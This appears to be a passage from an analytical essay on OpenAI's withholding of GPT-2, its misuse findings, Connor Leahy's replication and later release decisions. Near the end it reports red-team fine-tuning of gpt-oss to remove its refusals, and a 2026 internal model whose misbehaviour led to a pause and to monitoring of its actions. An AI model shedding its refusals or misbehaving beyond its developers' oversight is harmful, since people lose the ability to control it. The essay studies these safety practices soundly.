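Lipton conceded much of his case that GPT-2 was not news when he agreed that the public should know the state of the art. If an informed outsider did not know what language models could do, journalists had something to report. His complaint about how OpenAI presented GPT-2 still stands, and both Howard, who defended the company, and Brundage, who worked there, accepted a version of it.

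## Whether the caution was justified by the harm or by the precedent

OpenAI could defend withholding GPT-2 on the grounds that people would do harm with the model, or that laboratories should practise caution before they build something dangerous, while mistakes still do little harm. It used both arguments in its announcement, listing likely misuses and saying that the field would eventually have to settle its publication norms. It offered its own decision as a case study.

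Lipton's main argument addresses only the harm defence. Even if withholding GPT-2 prevented no harm, it could still be good practice, as a fire drill is in a building that is not on fire. Lipton answered the precedent defence in one clause of his reply to Kaj, writing that "a PR stunt is the wrong vehicle" for starting a serious discussion of malicious uses. He added that such a discussion has to consider the underlying social problems and the actual threats. He was objecting to how OpenAI conducted the exercise, and did not say whether laboratories should hold such exercises.

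### What OpenAI found in nine months

OpenAI published its evidence on harm when it released the largest version in November 2019. Part of that evidence, included in the report by Solaiman and colleagues, came from a survey by Sarah Kreps of Cornell University and Miles McCain. OpenAI had each of the three larger versions write 300 news stories, all continuing the first sentence of a New York Times article about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship. A program removed stray advertisements, but nobody picked the best stories. Kreps and McCain recruited 200 people per version through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each person read one story and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was, and the researchers combined the ratings into a credibility score from 1 to 10.

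The 355-million-parameter version averaged 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the largest 6.91. The difference between the top two was not statistically significant. OpenAI said the small gain made it more inclined to release the largest version, since the 774-million version was already public.

Readers in the survey were forgiving. Several suspected fake news, and one noticed that a story mentioned two long nuclear wars between the United States and North Korea, but none suggested that the story had no human author. The survey shows that GPT-2 could fool people, but not that a propagandist would gain much by using it instead of hiring writers.

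Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies tested a more specific danger by fine-tuning GPT-2 on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist writing. The resulting models quickly picked up each ideology's vocabulary and mostly kept to its positions, but there were lapses. For example, the white supremacist model briefly called for the destruction of Christianity.

OpenAI also trained a program to detect GPT-2's writing. On a test set split evenly between human and generated texts, it was right about 95% of the time. Its flags would be less reliable on a website where people wrote most of the text. Suppose that 1,000 of 100,000 posts are machine-written and the detector is right about 95% of the posts of either kind. It catches 950 machine-written posts but also flags 4,950 human ones, so about five in six of the posts it flags are human. OpenAI thought the detector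 wasn't accurate enough for anyone to rely on it alone.

OpenAI reported "no strong evidence" of actual misuse so far. Its staff had watched public forums, including some with a history of spreading disinformation. They found people who talked about misusing GPT-2 but showed little technical understanding, and no sign that anyone was writing the code to do it. Solaiman and colleagues believed that media attention after the announcement had prompted this talk, which had declined by mid-May. Lipton could have used this against OpenAI, because it suggests the publicity gave some people the idea.

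The lack of visible misuse is weak evidence that an immediate release would have been safe. Skilled groups do not plan on public forums, and Solaiman and colleagues knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and similar models. OpenAI had also withheld the largest version for the whole period its report covered. The 774-million-parameter version provides better evidence, because readers found its stories nearly as credible as the largest version's. It had caused no visible harm since its release in August, but it had been public for less than three months.

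### How misuse turned out

OpenAI could observe misuse more closely with GPT-3, the next model in the series. From June 2020 it let customers use GPT-3 through an online interface while keeping the weights, so it could watch for abuse and cut off access. In *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), OpenAI reported that it had stopped hundreds of users who attempted misuse. It had prepared mainly for political disinformation and malicious software, but it also had to deal with spam for dubious medical products and role-played racist fantasies. Spam was on its 2019 list of possible misuses, but OpenAI had not expected these kinds of misuse to be so common.

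OpenAI made a mistake with GPT-3 that bears directly on GPT-2. It still worried most about long passages, so it began by limiting the length of the output. In a pilot study, the limits had little effect on how often users broke the rules. OpenAI came to believe that short posts that draw attention to misleading content could be the greater risk. If so, GPT-2's distinctive ability to write long passages was not what propagandists most needed. However, OpenAI could count only the people it caught, and a skilled disinformation team is harder to catch than a seller of fake medicine.

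OpenAI's concern about disinformation faded further in April 2025, when it revised its safety framework and stopped treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk, according to *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025).

Clark had defended the decision on Twitter in 2019. Five years later, he wrote that every misuse on OpenAI's list of forecasts had happened, but mostly "with significantly better AI systems that came out far later". The effects had also been less significant than OpenAI expected, at least up to 2024. He thought the most disruptive use was probably people churning out low-grade text to make money, which OpenAI had not listed.

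Clark thought OpenAI had imagined the wrong kind of misuser. Its staff had asked what "an evil OpenAI" would do with the technology, but few organisations have comparable skills. He said much of the disruptive use came only after products such as ChatGPT made the technology easy to operate. OpenAI had partly foreseen this. Solaiman and colleagues warned in 2019 that an easy interface could let unskilled people do harm, but said it was hard to predict when.

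Clark's judgement weakens the harm defence more than Lipton's argument about substitutes did. If Clark is right, there was little harm to prevent in 2019, whether or not others could build the model, and a nine-month delay was too short to help much with misuse that was still years away.

Clark was also making an argument about current policy, with GPT-2 as his cautionary example. By 2024 he worked at Anthropic, a rival laboratory, and had grown wary of proposals such as licences for AI developers, which he feared would give governments lasting power based on uncertain forecasts. But he was criticising his own work, and OpenAI's findings from 2019 and 2022 are broadly consistent with his view. He still supported one proposal from the announcement, that governments should monitor what AI systems can do and how they affect society.

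### Connor Leahy's replication

The precedent defence does not depend on any of these forecasts. In June 2019 it persuaded Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich who had rejected the harm defence. Leahy had taught himself machine learning in his free time. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, he described spending about 200 hours and between 600 and 800 euros building his own version of the largest GPT-2. Google provided the computing for free. He said he would publish the model on 1 July "if, and only if, no one shows me a convincing reason not to".

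Leahy gave his reasons in an essay of about 11,000 words, arguing among other things that releasing the model might help people learn to cope with misinformation online. He asked readers to change his mind. *The Hacker Learns to Trust*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, quotes his account of what followed. Clark and two of GPT-2's creators, Alec Radford and Jeff Wu, talked with him for an hour. Clark told him about possible dangers of the model and how governments and intelligence agencies work. Leahy came away thinking that OpenAI had debated the decision more thoroughly than its announcement suggested, but he "still wasn't really convinced to not release".

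Leahy then talked to Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, and an argument about norms changed his mind. The argument was that someone will eventually build a truly dangerous model, and researchers need to have accepted safety norms by then. Researchers are under constant pressure to publish first, so anyone who delays for safety's sake puts themselves at a disadvantage. Unless colleagues respect such delays, even when the worry turns out to be mistaken, laboratories will compete by cutting precautions. On this view, Leahy had a reason to hold back whether or not GPT-2 was dangerous. On 13 June, a week after his essay, he announced that he would not release the model, though he still stood by most of what he had written about GPT-2 itself.

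Leahy gave up little by holding back his model, because it was poor. In *Addendum*, posted the same day, he gave its perplexity on LAMBADA as 109.5. The largest GPT-2 scored 8.6, and the small version that anyone could download scored 35.1. He had used as much hardware as OpenAI but had set up the training differently, and mistakes in his tests had hidden the problem. He thought the faults were easy to fix and that someone might use his model as a shortcut to a better one, so publishing it could still have had some effect.

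One reader on LessWrong doubted how much the case proved, calling the gesture purely symbolic and suggesting that Leahy had found a dignified way out of an embarrassing failure. Leahy agreed that it was mostly symbolic. The same reader also argued that Leahy would not have changed his mind unless people had taken him seriously and treated him with respect. The post's author thought this mattered less than the arguments, noting that Leahy's friendly hour with OpenAI, the best-known organisation involved, had not changed his decision.

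The post also praised Leahy for avoiding the "unilateralist's curse", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a problem that arises when several parties can each take a step that affects everyone, so the most optimistic of them decides for all. Suppose releasing a model would be a mistake, and each of ten groups able to release it has a 10% chance of wrongly thinking it safe. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one releases it is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Groups can lower that chance by consulting one another and respecting each other's doubts, as Leahy did. But nearly all of them have to take part, and the Brown students released a working model ten weeks after Leahy backed down.

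If the model used for practice turns out to be harmless, people may also remember the episode as a false alarm and take the next warning less seriously. Leahy's argument leaves out this risk.

### The dispute over GPT-2 in 2025

OpenAI later described its caution as excessive. Its *How we think about safety and alignment*, published in 2025, contrasted two views of how artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at all cognitive tasks, might arrive. If AGI comes in a sudden jump, laboratories can only practise for that moment, by "treating the systems of today with outsized caution relative to their apparent power". OpenAI said it had taken this approach with GPT-2. It now expected gradual progress, in which a laboratory learns how to make its next system safe by releasing the current one and studying how people use it, an approach OpenAI calls iterative deployment.

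OpenAI appears to have softened the passage after publication. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, Zvi Mowshowitz quoted a version containing the phrase "a level of caution disproportionate to their apparent power". In the later wording, OpenAI describes the caution as a source of "safety lessons" and says it "initially" didn't release GPT-2. Both versions imply that the model itself did not warrant so much caution.

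Brundage, who had since left OpenAI, accused the company of rewriting history (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*). He wrote that the GPT-2 release was "100% consistent" with iterative deployment and had foreshadowed it, because OpenAI had released the model in steps and shared what it learned at each step. He denied that a belief in a sudden jump had played any part. He was most worried by the burden of proof he saw in the passage, under which a company keeps releasing models unless someone has overwhelming evidence of imminent danger.

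Each side is partly right. OpenAI did want the practice, as its announcement shows and its staff later told Shevlane, but that doesn't mean it expected a jump. Clark remembered worrying about the successors OpenAI could build by scaling up GPT-2, which suggests he expected steady progress, so the evidence favours Brundage on this point. His description of the release fits May to November better than February, though, when OpenAI had promised to discuss its strategy again in six months but had not announced a series of releases.

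Both sides also had an interest in defending their positions. Brundage had helped make the decision to withhold GPT-2. OpenAI was selling access to its models, and The Decoder pointed out in *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory* that learning from released products suits the company's commercial strategy.

Mowshowitz defended the 2019 decision on different grounds. He argued that although the concerns look silly now, nobody knew in February 2019 what would happen if OpenAI released the full model at once, as critics wanted. In his view, OpenAI found out while it could still turn the model off, but this overstates how much control it had. OpenAI published the weights at each stage, so it could withhold the next size but could not take back the last one. It could cut off access to GPT-3, which it ran on its own systems. Mowshowitz makes much the same distinction himself,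 arguing that a laboratory can responsibly move faster when it keeps control of the model.

Even with that control, a laboratory learns less from its last release if the next system is very different. Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when companies release often and change little each time, and that this may not be practical for some of OpenAI's systems.

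### Lipton's questions in later release decisions

Lipton's criticism suggests some questions for any laboratory deciding whether to release a model. Can the model do something that other models cannot? What would a delay achieve? Has the laboratory published evidence about the danger?

OpenAI addressed all of these in August 2025, when it released two gpt-oss models. *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) describes them as the company's first open-weight language models since GPT-2. Before the release, OpenAI researchers Wallace, Watkins and colleagues tried to make the larger model as dangerous as they could, as they report in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). They first rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests until it almost never refused. They then trained one version on biology, with specialist data and a web browser, and another on hacking exercises.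 They were imitating an attacker who could spend millions of dollars on computing but could not build such a model from scratch.

Even after this training, the model did worse on most of the biology tests than o3, whose weights OpenAI keeps private and which it had rated below its "High" danger level. The biology version was generally more capable than open-weight models such as DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2, but usually by a small margin. On tests run with the nonprofit SecureBio, it averaged about three to five points more than DeepSeek's model with a browser. The researchers had not given the rival models the same malicious training, so the comparison probably exaggerates how much gpt-oss added. They concluded that gpt-oss posed minimal additional risk.

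This is close to Lipton's reasoning about GPT-2, but OpenAI applied a stricter test. Lipton counted models that other laboratories could soon build, while Wallace and colleagues counted only models that people could already use. Several of these were nearly as capable, so OpenAI could have prevented little misuse by delaying release.

If a laboratory only compares a new model with those already available, a series of small advances could still lead to a dangerous model, because each release, including gpt-oss, becomes part of the standard for judging the next. OpenAI therefore also asked, in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), whether an attacker could bring the model up to the "High" level, a threshold that does not change when rivals improve. Its internal safety group concluded that an attacker could not.

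OpenAI also published far more evidence than it had in 2019, when it warned of impersonation without running an experiment on it. Three groups of outside experts reviewed its method, and OpenAI adopted many of their suggestions. It kept the maliciously trained versions private, so outsiders could not check all the results directly.

In 2026, OpenAI paused access to a model because of the model's own failures, not because of misuse. OpenAI had trained the model, described in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), to work on long tasks and was using it internally on a limited basis. It failed in ways that the company's existing tests had not covered. OpenAI used the failures to design new tests, trained the model to behave better and began monitoring whole sequences of its actions, then restored limited access.

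Lipton's argument about substitutes is weak in a case like this. When a model misbehaves on its developer's own computers, the developer can stop it by switching it off, even if many similar models exist elsewhere. OpenAI also used the pause to correct the model, whereas in 2019 it spent the delay mostly studying GPT-2 and waiting for others to adapt. Outsiders have less evidence than they had with gpt-oss, because they cannot test an internal model and must rely on the company's account of what went wrong.
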